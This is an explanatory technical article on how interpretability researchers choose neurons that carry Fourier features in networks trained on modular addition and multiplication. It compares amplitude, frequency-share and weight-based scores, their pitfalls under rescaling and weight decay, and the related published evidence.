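# Picking neurons by highest preactivation to find which ones carry a Fourier feature

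## Neurons, preactivations and Fourier features

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, based on its weights and internal values. Researchers often use arithmetic as a test case because they know the right answer to every problem and can often run the network on all of them. Networks trained on arithmetic tend to represent numbers with sine and cosine waves, which researchers call Fourier features. A hidden layer may have hundreds of neurons, so a researcher who wants to study one wave closely has to choose which neurons to examine. One way is to score each neuron by how strongly its preactivation follows the wave and keep the highest scorers. The preactivation is the weighted sum that enters the neuron, before the nonlinearity is applied.

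### Modular addition and a small network that does it

The standard task is addition modulo p, which means adding two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and keeping the remainder after division by p. With p = 12 this is clock arithmetic. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 and ends at 1, because 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). Researchers usually take a prime p, such as 23, 59 or 113. For p = 113 there are only 12,769 pairs (a, b), few enough to record every neuron's activity on every pair.

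A network with one hidden layer is enough for the task. It receives a as a list of p numbers, all zero except for a 1 in position a, and it receives b in the same form. Together these make an input x of length 2p. Each neuron in the hidden layer computes

z = w·x + b,

where w holds the neuron's incoming weights and b is a constant, the bias. This z is the preactivation. A nonlinearity then turns z into the neuron's activation; the usual choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. Finally, the neuron has one outgoing weight for each candidate answer c. The network multiplies the activation by that weight, adds up the results over all neurons, and so obtains a score for c, the logit. The candidate with the highest logit is the network's answer. (Many of the networks in this literature have no bias, and from here on b means only the second number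 in the sum.)

Because x contains just two 1s, the weighted sum picks out two weights and ignores the rest. If u(a) is the weight attached to the first number and v(b) the weight attached to the second, then

z(a, b) = u(a) + v(b),

and for the meeting above the preactivation is u(10) + v(3). Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, uses this form for the smallest possible case, a network with a single neuron, and points out that such a network cannot get the whole addition table right. Any solution involves several neurons.

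### Why waves

On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees. Ten o'clock is at 300 degrees, and adding three hours brings the angle to 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The circle wraps around, so there is no need to subtract 12. A point on a circle has two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so a network that places numbers on a circle represents each one by the cosine and sine of its angle.

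The hand can move k places per step instead of one, which puts the number a at the angle 2πka/p. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of cycles the wave cos(2πka/p) completes as a runs from 0 to p. For odd p, the frequencies from 1 to (p − 1)/2 are enough, because a wave of frequency p − k has the same values at whole numbers as one of frequency k, except that the sine changes sign. For p = 113, the cosines and sines of these 56 frequencies, together with a constant, make up the 113 functions of the Fourier basis. Any list of 113 numbers, including a neuron's weights u(0), …, u(112), can be written as a weighted sum of these functions in exactly one way.

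Suppose the part of u at frequency k is 3 cos(2πka/p) + 4 sin(2πka/p). This is a single wave whose height, or amplitude, is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Its phase is the shift that determines where it peaks. Shifting the wave along the circle changes the 3 and the 4 but not the 5, so using the cosine part alone as a score would miss neurons whose waves peak elsewhere. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes amplitude and phase this way for each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. The main network in the paper has p = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons. After training, each neuron's weights lie close to a single wave, and the neurons together cover all 11 frequencies, with about 46 neurons per frequency.

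### The rotation algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) began this line of work with *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the input pairs for p = 113, then reverse-engineered the algorithm it had learned. In this network, an attention mechanism combines the inputs before a layer of 512 ReLU neurons.

1. The network turns a and b into rotations: it looks up the cosine and sine of 2πka/p and of 2πkb/p, for a few frequencies k.
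2. It combines the rotations with the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and its counterpart for the sine. The result is the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/p.
3. For each candidate c it rotates back by c, which gives cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c.
4. It adds these cosines over its frequencies, with a weight on each. The total is the logit for c.

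The last step matters because a single cosine separates the candidates poorly. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, a candidate that is 8 away from the right answer scores 0.998, and the maximum is 1. The same candidate scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two waves rules it out. A candidate 16 away scores 0.994 and 0.961 at these frequencies, but its score at frequency 52 is negative. Nanda and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the five cosines to the logits and explained 95% of their variance. When they deleted all the other frequencies from the logits, the loss fell by 70%.

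Step 2 needs products of waves in a with waves in b, and attention can supply some of those. A plain network with one hidden layer has to get them from the nonlinearity. The algebra is easiest with squaring in place of ReLU. Take a neuron whose preactivation is cos α + cos β, where α = 2πka/p plus one phase and β = 2πkb/p plus another. Its activation is

(cos α + cos β)² = 1 + ½ cos 2α + ½ cos 2β + cos(α − β) + cos(α + β).

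Squaring produces the last term, a wave in a + b. If the outgoing weights form a wave of the same frequency, with a phase equal to the sum of the two incoming phases, their product with that term contains ½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which the rotation algorithm requires. The unwanted terms depend on each neuron's phases and largely cancel when summed over many neurons with different phases.

Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Where Do Features Come From?*, report a proof for squaring networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons. It shows that every solution with the widest possible margin between right and wrong answers has weights of exactly this shape, with phases that add up and every frequency in use. For ReLU, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) contains a proof that cosine weights with random incoming phases give the right sum with probability tending to 1 as the number of neurons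 grows.

For anyone who ranks neurons by preactivation, the algebra has an awkward consequence. In the plain network, z(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) is a wave in a plus a wave in b. It has no component that is a wave in the sum a + b. A high score at frequency k therefore tells a researcher that the neuron receives the inputs at that frequency, and the addition itself happens afterwards. (In a transformer the attention step comes first, so a preactivation there can already contain products.)

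Zhong and colleagues later found that some networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. They named this procedure Pizza, to distinguish it from the Clock procedure of 2023. The Pizza logit has an extra factor |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, so it shrinks for certain distances between a and b. They tested both formulas on a transformer with its attention held constant, which makes it equivalent to a plain network. When they isolated one circle at a time in its input layer, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. Both procedures start from the same cosines and sines, so it makes sense to look for neurons by frequency under either.

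### Picking a few neurons

For the 2023 transformer, a full record of the hidden layer is 512 tables of 12,769 numbers. That is too much to read, so researchers plot a handful of neurons and hope that the rest are similar. Nanda and colleagues show the activations of neurons 0 to 4. *Assign and Add* (2026), which studies a model that does modular addition as part of a longer task, shows the preactivations of neuron 70 over all pairs beside the theoretical pattern for frequency 11. The two match almost perfectly.

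Instead of choosing neurons arbitrarily, one can rank them by the size of their preactivations, overall or at a chosen frequency, and keep the top few. Published work more often uses a related score than this exact one. Nanda et al. measured how much of the variance in a neuron's activation a single frequency explains. He et al. took amplitudes from the weights. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ranks frequencies rather than neurons, by their total power in the first layer's weights.

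### Three things "carries the feature" can mean

Saying that neuron 70 carries frequency 11 may mean that the neuron's value rises and falls with a wave of that frequency as the inputs change, that the neuron writes the wave to later layers through its outgoing weights, or that the network's answers get worse without the neuron.

Preactivation measures only whether the value varies with the wave. The formula for z doesn't include the outgoing weights, so setting them all to zero leaves the preactivation unchanged, even though the neuron no longer affects any logit. Rescaling causes a subtler problem. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights (and its bias, if it has one) by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, but makes the neuron's preactivation ten times as large, so it ranks higher. How much this matters depends on the network. In the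 one that He and colleagues trained, amplitudes were nearly equal across neurons, so there was little room for such distortion.

A neuron can also have a large preactivation and zero activation. Memana constructs a ReLU neuron that starts out active but, under training, reaches a state in which its preactivation is zero or negative on every pair, so it outputs zero from then on. Its preactivation still varies with a and b, with equal amplitude at every frequency. A free constant in the construction can make that amplitude arbitrarily large, so a ranking by raw amplitude could put this dead neuron first.

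There is evidence of this gap in language models. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared methods for ranking the 768 entries of a word's internal representation in M-BERT, a multilingual model, by their relevance to attributes such as tense and gender. For each ranking, they trained a classifier to read the attribute off the top entries, and they also altered the top entries to see whether the model's predicted word changed accordingly. The ranking that did best on the classifier test for small sets of entries did poorly on the alteration test. The most effective ranking on the alteration test came from the simplest method, which compares an entry's average value between, say, masculine and feminine words. That method's score is based only on values, as a preactivation score is, so a score of this kind can be a good guide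 to what a model uses, even though it does not measure use.

Even with an intervention, it is hard to tell what a model needs. In one layer, for Spanish gender, Antverg and Belinkov set 50 top-ranked entries to zero, and only 1% of predictions were wrong. When they instead shifted 50 entries from the same ranking towards the other gender, 49% were wrong, and in 37% of all cases the model produced the same word with a different gender. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) similarly reports that a high activation in a sparse autoencoder's unit did not reliably indicate influence on the output. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that re-express a language model's activations as a large set of rarely active units.

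### Ranking neurons and ranking inputs

A table can record a hidden layer's values, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input pair. A researcher ranks neurons for a feature by computing one number per row, such as its amplitude at frequency 11, and comparing the rows. To rank inputs for a single neuron, the researcher sorts the values in its row, and the pairs with the highest values are the neuron's top inputs. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, call a row of activations the neuron's activation vector. They describe showing people the inputs with the highest activations and asking whether an explanation of the neuron fits them, which is perhaps the most common way to check such an explanation.

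Both operations involve high values, so they are easy to confuse. Two neurons of frequency 11 with different phases can have the same amplitude, and so the same rank, but share none of their top input pairs. A neuron can also have a clear top input but no dominant frequency. In another of Memana's constructions, a neuron stays active on exactly one pair, and its preactivation there grows without limit. For p = 113, each of the 56 frequencies ends up with 1/56 of the variation in that neuron's weights.

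## How the ranking is computed

Ranking a layer's neurons at frequency k means reducing each neuron's p² preactivations to a single number. In a small network, the procedure has five steps.

1. Run the network on all p² pairs (a, b) and record every neuron's preactivation on each pair.
2. Arrange each neuron's values in a p × p grid, with a row for each a and a column for each b, and subtract the grid's mean.
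3. Project the grid on a cosine and on a sine of frequency k. To project, multiply each entry by the wave's value at that pair, add up the products and divide by p²/2.
4. Combine the two results into an amplitude.
5. Sort the neurons by amplitude and keep the top n.

Write s for the sum a + b and w_k for the angle 2πk/p. For waves in the sum, steps 3 and 4 are

C_k = (2/p²) Σ z(a, b) cos(w_k s)

S_k = (2/p²) Σ z(a, b) sin(w_k s)

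A_k = √(C_k² + S_k²)

with each total running over all pairs. The factor 2 appears because a squared cosine averages ½ over the grid. With it, a neuron whose preactivation is 3 cos(w₅s) gets C₅ = 3, the height of its wave. Waves of other frequencies add nothing to C₅ or S₅, because their products with the frequency-5 waves cancel over the full grid. That cancellation requires all the pairs. On a random 30% of them it is only approximate, and a strong wave at frequency 9 would leak into the score for frequency 5.

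A grid has two directions, a and b, so it can hold waves other than those in the sum a + b. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) write out the whole decomposition for p = 113 in *The Local Interaction Basis*. The 12,769 values become one constant and 6,384 waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. Some waves run along a or b alone, and others follow a combination such as 7a + 7b or 3a − 8b. The waves are orthogonal, meaning the product of any two different ones averages to zero, so their variances add, with a wave of amplitude A contributing A²/2.

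Four of the waves belong to frequency k: the one in a, the one in b, the one in a + b and the one in a − b. It matters whether a score counts them together. Take the preactivation cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b), which equals ½ cos(w_k(a + b)) + ½ cos(w_k(a − b)). Its largest single wave holds only half of the variance, although nothing in it has any other frequency. Bushnaq and colleagues handle such cases by labelling the pair as a product. A simple alternative is to let A_k² be the sum of the four squared amplitudes. The frequency share is then

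F_k = A_k² / (2 Var z),

where Var z is the variance of the preactivation over the grid. Bushnaq and colleagues used a share of this kind, for one Fourier term at a time, to judge how pure their features were. Those features were directions that mix many neurons, so the study is a precedent for the formula and not for ranking neurons by it.

### Using the weights alone

In a plain network with one hidden layer there is no need to run anything. The preactivation is u(a) + v(b), plus a bias if there is one, so its waves are the waves in the two lists of weights. The amplitude of u at frequency k is

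A_k(u) = (2/p) √[(Σ u(a) cos(w_k a))² + (Σ u(a) sin(w_k a))²],

the amplitude of v has the same form, and A_k = √(A_k(u)² + A_k(v)²). This agrees exactly with the grid version. When one projects the grid on cos(w_k a), the v(b) part drops out, because the cosine sums to zero over a. For p = 113 the calculation uses 226 weights per neuron in place of 12,769 preactivations.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* uses a squared form of this score, defining a neuron's power at frequency k as the squared magnitude for u plus the squared magnitude for v. On average, a neuron's strongest frequency held 66.7% of its power in networks trained the ordinary way, and 88.4% after the researchers made the size of the learning signal equal for all neurons. Both figures are well below the 100% of a single clean wave, so sorting neurons by amplitude at k will mix pure ones with impure ones.

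Computing a neuron's frequency share from its weights avoids running the network, which saves more computation as the number of inputs grows. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) trains a network of 2,944 neurons to add four numbers modulo 47. The network has 4,879,681 possible inputs, but each neuron has only 188 incoming weights. The paper plots the largest normalized power in those weights, which is a frequency share.

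Transformers are harder because attention can weight the two numbers differently for different inputs, in which case no fixed u and v exist. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by studying a transformer with constant attention and p = 59. Each number gets a weight of ½, so neuron i has the preactivation ½OV(a)_i + ½OV(b)_i, where OV(a)_i is what the neuron receives from the number a through the embedding and attention matrices. For most of the 512 neurons, the largest frequency accounted for more than 96% of the variance in the preactivation.

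The transformer in *Assign and Add* has ordinary attention, but the weights give a good approximation. The vector that enters its hidden layer points in almost the same direction as the sum of the two numbers' OV vectors. When the researchers ran only that path, followed by the hidden layer and output matrix, they got the right answer on 99.94% of pairs. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which ignores length, so the comparison supports a frequency share read from the weights better than it supports an amplitude.

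### Five meanings of "highest"

Amplitude is one of several scores that could stand in for "highest preactivation". Three invented neurons show how far the scores can disagree:

- Neuron 1 has the preactivation 5 + cos(w₅s).
- Neuron 2 has the preactivation 3 cos(w₅s) + 4 cos(w₉s).
- Neuron 3 has the preactivation −1 + 2 cos(w₅s).

All three depend only on the sum s, so they represent neurons after an attention layer or in a second hidden layer.

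| Score | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest raw value | 6 | 7 | 1 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Amplitude at k = 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Frequency share at k = 5 | 100% | 36% | 100% | 1 and 3 tie, then 2 |
| Correlation with cos(w₅s) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 and 3 tie, then 2 |
| Inverse participation ratio | 1 | 0.54 | 1 | 1 and 3 tie, then 2 |

Ranking neurons by their largest raw value is the most literal reading of "highest preactivation", but it is the least useful for finding a wave. Neuron 1 reaches 6, but 5 of that is a constant. Neuron 2 reaches 7, but more than half of that comes from frequency 9. Taking absolute values first doesn't help, because neuron 3's score then rises to about 3 on inputs where its preactivation is near −3 and a ReLU outputs zero.

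Ranking by amplitude at k = 5 ignores both the constant and the other frequency. Neuron 2 comes first because it has the largest frequency-5 wave. It may still be a poor choice for studying frequency 5, because that frequency accounts for only 3²/(3² + 4²) = 36% of its variance, and the other 64% is at frequency 9.

Trained networks do contain neurons of this mixed kind. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes "simple neurons", which have one frequency, and "fine-tuning neurons", which combine several. One fine-tuning neuron has its strongest frequencies at 27, 35 and 19. This neuron could place high in three separate amplitude rankings, and would have a modest frequency share in each. Memana's constructed neuron, which has equal power at every frequency, is the extreme case.

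The square of a neuron's correlation with a test wave equals its frequency share when the test wave has the right phase. Neuron 2's correlation with cos(w₅s) is 0.6, and 0.6² is 0.36, which matches its 36% share. If its frequency-5 wave were shifted by a quarter of a cycle, the correlation with that cosine would fall to zero, but the share would stay at 36%. Fitting the sine and cosine together avoids this problem, because the fraction of variance the fit explains, R², equals the frequency share whatever the phase.

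The inverse participation ratio measures how concentrated a spectrum is without requiring a chosen frequency. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, define it as the sum of the fourth powers of the Fourier coefficients, divided by the square of the sum of their squares. Using one squared amplitude per frequency, neuron 2, with squared amplitudes of 9 and 16, scores (9² + 16²)/(9 + 16)² = 0.54. The score is 1 for a neuron with a single frequency and 1/56 for one with equal power at all 56 frequencies of p = 113. Liu and Lu use the ratio as a pruning criterion and compute it from a neuron's outgoing weights, not its preactivations.

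A pure frequency-9 neuron also scores 1 on this ratio, so anyone looking for frequency 5 has to check separately which frequency dominates. A standard complex Fourier transform gives a pure wave a score of ½ instead, because it splits each wave into two equal entries. If one also forgets to subtract the mean, neuron 1 scores 0.96, almost entirely because of its constant, and neuron 3 scores 0.33.

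In practice, the better approach is to require a high frequency share first and then sort the remaining neurons by amplitude. Sorting by share cannot separate neurons 1 and 3, and in a network like the one Yip and colleagues studied, where most neurons exceed 96%, the order would depend on differences of a few percentage points.

### The constant and the ReLU

The constants in the example drop out of four of the five scores, but they affect how much the ReLU shrinks each neuron's frequency-5 wave. Neuron 1's preactivation never falls below 4, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged at 5 + cos(w₅s), and the wave keeps its height of 1. Neuron 3's preactivation is above zero only where cos(w₅s) exceeds ½, which is about a third of the inputs, and the ReLU outputs zero everywhere else. This reduces the wave's height from 2 to 2/3 − √3/(2π), or about 0.39. In neuron 2, the height falls from 3 to about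 1.5.

Ranking the neurons by amplitude at k = 5 therefore gives the order 2, 3, 1 on preactivations and 2, 1, 3 on activations. Nanda and colleagues scored activations in 2023, so their measurements may not match a preactivation ranking of the same network.

In a plain network, the ReLU does not change a neuron whose preactivation is always above zero. Such a neuron adds only a function of a and a function of b to each logit, and no wave in a + b, so it can have a large amplitude at k without helping to compute a + b. In some of the runs for *Grokking Can Be Steered*, between 20 and 50 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer became active on every input. They mainly added a constant to all the logits, and replacing each of them with its mean activation changed test accuracy by at most 0.003.

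### Rescaling a neuron

Raw value and amplitude are both open to the rescaling trick from the previous section. It works because, for any positive number α,

ReLU(αz) = max(0, αz) = α max(0, z) = α ReLU(z),

and so ReLU(αz)/α = ReLU(z). Dividing the outgoing weights by α therefore cancels a factor of α in the incoming weights and bias.

Applying this to neuron 3 with α = 10 changes its preactivation to −10 + 20 cos(w₅s), which has a largest value of 10 and an amplitude of 20. The neuron moves from last to first by raw value and from second to first by amplitude, but the network's logits stay the same on every input.

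Rescaling each neuron by its own α can put all the neurons that have any frequency-5 wave into any order by amplitude. The function that the network computes therefore doesn't determine this order, which depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights the training happened to reach. Rescaling doesn't change frequency share, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of F_k by α², so neuron 3 stays at 100%. Correlation and the inverse participation ratio are unaffected for the same reason.

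The exact cancellation is specific to ReLU and functions like it. Squaring allows a similar exchange, with the outgoing weights divided by α². GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that many language models use, allows the exchange only approximately.

### Does weight decay fix the scale?

There is a good reply to this objection. Most networks in this literature train with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. In its simplest form, weight decay amounts to adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Let I be the length of a neuron's incoming weight vector, including its bias, and O the length of its outgoing one. The neuron's part of the penalty is I² + O². Rescaling changes this to

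α²I² + O²/α²,

which is smallest when α² = O/I. At that point both lengths equal √(IO). The loss on the data is the same for every α, so the penalty alone settles the matter, and at a minimum of the total loss each neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of equal length. If neuron 3 began with I = O = 1, multiplying and dividing by 10 would raise its penalty from 2 to 100.01, and further training would undo the change.

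In a balanced network, a neuron's preactivation amplitude also indicates the size of its outgoing weights. For a plain neuron with a single frequency and no constant, the amplitude is proportional to I, and balance means that I = O. Sorting by amplitude therefore gives the same order as sorting by the product of the lengths I and O, which rescaling can't change.

How well this justifies the ranking depends on the network. The balance applies to a neuron's whole weight vector, not to its wave at frequency k alone. If much of the incoming vector's length comes from a constant or from other frequencies, as in neurons 1 and 2, the amplitude at k = 5 poorly predicts the outgoing weights.

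The derivation also assumes that training reaches a minimum of a single loss that includes the penalty. AdamW, a popular optimizer, instead rescales each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size and applies the decay as a separate step. The argument then no longer implies equal lengths, although they may still be roughly equal. This caveat applies to *Assign and Add*, which trains its model with AdamW and a decay of 0.02.

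*Grokking Can Be Steered* reset every neuron's incoming weights to a fixed length after each training step in one experiment. The outgoing lengths still varied, about as much as if 169 of the 256 neurons had outgoing weights of equal length and the rest had none. Ranking that network's neurons by incoming length would have produced a 256-way tie, regardless of what each neuron contributed downstream.

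Decay also influences which neurons end up large. In the ordinary networks of that study, about 84 of the 256 neurons finished with outgoing weights less than a tenth as long as the layer's average. According to the paper, a neuron whose learning signal is weak relative to the decay shrinks until it hardly matters. Giving all neurons a signal of equal size raised the effective number of neurons in use from about 154 to 254, and the network still computed its answers with the same Fourier method. So even in a well-balanced network, a neuron's size partly depends on the optimizer.

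A little weight decay may not limit the scale at all. In *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic with p = 97, with and without a penalty that pulls the length of the preactivation vector towards a fixed target. The baseline had weight decay of 0.001 and no penalty. Its largest singular value, which reflects how much the layer stretches the direction it stretches most, passed 52,000, compared with 36.5 under the penalty. Its dominant Fourier magnitude was smaller, at 1.2 compared with 4.8. The comparison is confounded because the baseline never learned to generalize and finished with 1.7% test accuracy. It still illustrates that overall size and the size of a wave can move in opposite directions, and that a cut-off such as "amplitude above 3" can't be reused from one network to another.

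One can avoid relying on decay by including the outgoing weights in the score. In the formula that Yip and colleagues derive for their transformer, a neuron's contribution to the logits is proportional to the amplitude of its preactivation times the amplitude of its outgoing weights. Rescaling by α leaves that product alone. Liu and Lu propose a score that needs no Fourier transform, which they name neuron strength:

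max|o| · ReLU(max|u| + max|v|),

where o stands for the outgoing weights. The second factor is a ceiling on the neuron's activation when it has no bias, so the product is a ceiling on what the neuron can add to any logit. The factors of α cancel here too. For modular addition, Liu and Lu found that neurons with high strength also tended to have a high inverse participation ratio. In trained networks, then, size and purity can go together, even though the algebra doesn't require it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* has a third option, the mean size of a neuron's activation times the length of its outgoing weights. These are no longer preactivation rankings in the strict sense, because each of them also measures what leaves the neuron.

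### How one published neuron was presented

The plot of neuron 70 in *Assign and Add* is about as close as the literature comes to showing a chosen neuron's preactivations against theory. The model is a two-layer transformer with 512 hidden neurons and no biases, trained to add numbers modulo 59 when some of the numbers appear as variables, such as b = 17 followed by b + 19. Exoo, Bietti and Sous predicted that a neuron's preactivation on the numbers n and m would have the form

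cos(w_k n + α) + cos(w_k m + β),

where α and β are now phases. The pattern that neuron 70 matched so closely is the one for k = 11, which they took from a construction that Andrey Gromov published in 2023.

The paper gives no rule for choosing neuron 70, no score for how well it matches, and no count of how many other neurons match equally well. The caption refers to it only as "a specific neuron". It may have come first in a ranking, or it may have been the first clean example that someone noticed. The number 70 is just its position in the layer.

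The omission would be harmless if nearly all 512 neurons were clean waves, because any of them would then give the same plot. If only a few were, the plot would show the best case, and would be weaker support for the paper's inference that the model implements the circuit known from earlier work. The 99.94% accuracy of the isolated path is good evidence that this part of the model does the addition, but it would be the same whatever shape the individual neurons had. Yip and colleagues avoided the problem for their own transformer by publishing a histogram of frequency shares for all 512 neurons. The equivalent for *Assign and Add* would take 118 numbers per neuron, all available from the weights.

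## Whether the chosen waves match the network

A ranking at frequency k is informative only if the network represents its inputs with the waves the researcher chose and each neuron responds mostly to one frequency. The procedure tests neither condition, because sorting 512 scores always puts some neuron first.

Even when all the weights are random, the neuron with the highest share at a frequency can be far above average. Suppose that p = 113 and that each neuron's weights on the first number are 113 independent draws from a normal distribution. Each of the 56 frequencies then holds 1.8% of the variation in a neuron's weights on average. In a layer of 512 such neurons, the highest share at frequency 5 is typically about 12%. A researcher who searches all 56 frequencies will typically find a neuron with about 18% at one of them.

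### A network that multiplies

The choice of waves can determine whether a network looks orderly or chaotic. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to compute a·b mod 113 for a and b from 1 to 112. The network had 512 ReLU neurons and was trained on 30% of the pairs, using the architecture and training settings of the 2023 addition study. It memorized those pairs by about epoch 500, learned the general rule between epochs 9,000 and 14,000, and finished with 100% test accuracy.

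Nguyen recorded each neuron's activation on all 12,544 pairs and computed the largest fraction of its energy (its squared Fourier coefficients) at any single frequency. In the ordinary Fourier basis, no neuron had more than 85% at one frequency, and the average was 5.4%. No frequency stood out in the network's input embedding either. Earlier researchers had found similarly dense spectra and reported that multiplication, unlike addition, uses all the frequencies.

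Nguyen then reordered the inputs using the discrete logarithm. For example, modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. Every number from 1 to 6 appears once in each cycle, and the exponent that produces it is its discrete logarithm to base 3.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

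We can multiply 4 by 5 by adding their logarithms, which are also 4 and 5, to get 9. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 9 is equivalent to 3, and the number with logarithm 3 is 6. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 after division by 7. Multiplication modulo 7 is therefore addition modulo 6 with the numbers in another order. In the same way, multiplication modulo 113 is addition modulo 112, and 3 again works as the base.

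With the inputs in logarithmic order, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their energy at one frequency, and the average share rose to 92.5%. Frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56 stood out in the embedding. Plots of individual neurons, which had looked like noise, showed the diagonal stripes of a wave in the sum of the two logarithms. Nguyen concludes that the network converts multiplication into addition and then applies the rotation algorithm known from addition.

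The ordinary basis misses all this because it spreads a single wave in the logarithm over many frequencies. If a list of 113 weights follows such a wave, with a zero at a = 0, a classical result on Gauss sums implies that none of the 56 ordinary frequencies holds more than 2/56, or 3.6%, of its energy. (Nguyen's ordinary basis has 112 points, because the task leaves out zero, so its figures differ a little.) Ranking neurons at ordinary frequency 5 would still produce a top neuron, but the frequency-5 wave would be only a small part of a perfectly regular neuron, and the researcher would be studying the wrong wave.

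Nguyen's ordering of the inputs comes from the arithmetic of the task, and the same order applies to all 512 neurons. This constraint matters because, with complete freedom, one could arrange the inputs so that a neuron's weights rise steadily and then fall, and almost any neuron would resemble a wave. The only choice is the base. There are 48 possible bases modulo 113, and switching between them renames the frequencies without changing how much energy any neuron has at its strongest frequency.

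Nguyen scored activations, so 496 is not a count of neurons with pure preactivations. That count would probably be high too, since the embedding has only four strong frequencies in logarithmic order, but Nguyen did not measure it. Nguyen found the mechanism for ten primes between 59 and 113, but for 113 it appeared in only about 80% of the random starts tried, and the study does not describe what the other networks learned. Knowing the task is therefore not enough to determine which basis a particular network uses.

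### Evidence that neurons keep to one frequency

For addition, the most direct evidence is still from 2023, when Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with sines and cosines of a single frequency and products of pairs of them. These terms cover the four waves that a frequency share counts, so the quality of the fit is close to that share computed on activations. Nanda and colleagues considered only the five frequencies they had already found elsewhere in the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

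They then replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with the fitted formulas and left the other 79 alone. The loss rose by 3% and the accuracy didn't change. In a stricter version, they kept only the parts of the formulas that are waves in a + b, and the loss fell by 77%. The parts of the activations that the formulas leave out are evidently unimportant to the answers.

When the researchers grouped the 433 neurons by best-fitting frequency, each group's weights to the logits contained almost nothing but a sine and cosine of that frequency. For example, only frequency 14 was visible in the weights from the 44 neurons with that frequency. This is good support for ranking neurons by frequency in this network, because the incoming and outgoing sides could have had different frequencies.

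Theory also gives a reason to expect single frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn to combine two elements of a finite group. A group is a set with an operation that, like addition modulo p, is associative and reversible. Any function on a group's elements decomposes into components that belong to the group's irreducible representations. These components are the Fourier waves for addition modulo p and waves in the discrete logarithm for multiplication modulo 113, so the theory also covers Nguyen's task and predicts the basis Nguyen found.

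The central theorem is that each neuron almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation in both its incoming and outgoing weights. A real-valued wave and its mirror image together count as one representation. The proof has three steps.

1. While the network's outputs are small, a simplified loss approximates the real one, and under it each neuron evolves separately, climbing an energy function of its own weights.
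2. The climb can stop at points where the neuron mixes several representations, but those points are either unstable or reachable only from a negligible set of starting weights.
3. A random start therefore misses them with probability one and leads to a point with a single representation.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The neurons square their preactivations instead of applying ReLU, the network trains on the complete table, and each weight vector stays at unit length. The theorem describes the limit of infinite training time under the simplified loss, but the proof that this loss tracks the real one holds only for a finite time. The theorem makes it unsurprising that trained networks have single-frequency neurons, but it doesn't guarantee them in a ReLU network trained on 30% of the pairs.

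For some groups, a neuron doesn't have a single amplitude for each frequency. In the group of rotations of a tetrahedron, the order of two rotations affects the result, and one of the irreducible representations consists of 3 × 3 matrices. A neuron's component for that representation is a matrix of nine coefficients. He and colleagues show that training reduces this matrix to rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. To order neurons by size, one would still have to combine all the entries into a single number.

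### Neurons that mix frequencies

Memana shows that training a lone ReLU neuron on the whole addition table without weight decay does not always produce a single frequency. In its counterexample, the neuron starts out active only on the pair (0, 0), and its outgoing weight to the correct answer is lower than its weights to the others. Being active therefore makes the prediction worse, so training lowers the preactivation until it reaches zero. The neuron is then dead, meaning inactive on every pair, and learning stops.

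At that point the neuron's incoming weights are 0 for the number 0 and the same negative value for every other number. Apart from their mean, these weights form a single spike, so their energy is equal at all frequencies. Every starting point in a small region around the original one leads to the same outcome, so this outcome has a positive probability under random initialization. The outcome of Memana's other construction, whose neuron stays active on one pair, also has a positive probability.

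This refutes the general claim that training must align a neuron with one frequency, but it is weak evidence about ordinary networks. The constructions require a neuron that is active on exactly one pair. Random weights make a typical neuron active on about half of the pairs, so such a neuron is very improbable when p = 113. The constructions also require an activation function that is exactly zero over a region of inputs. Squaring has no such region, so they don't conflict with the theorem of He and colleagues. Memana leaves the question open for functions such as softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU that is always positive.

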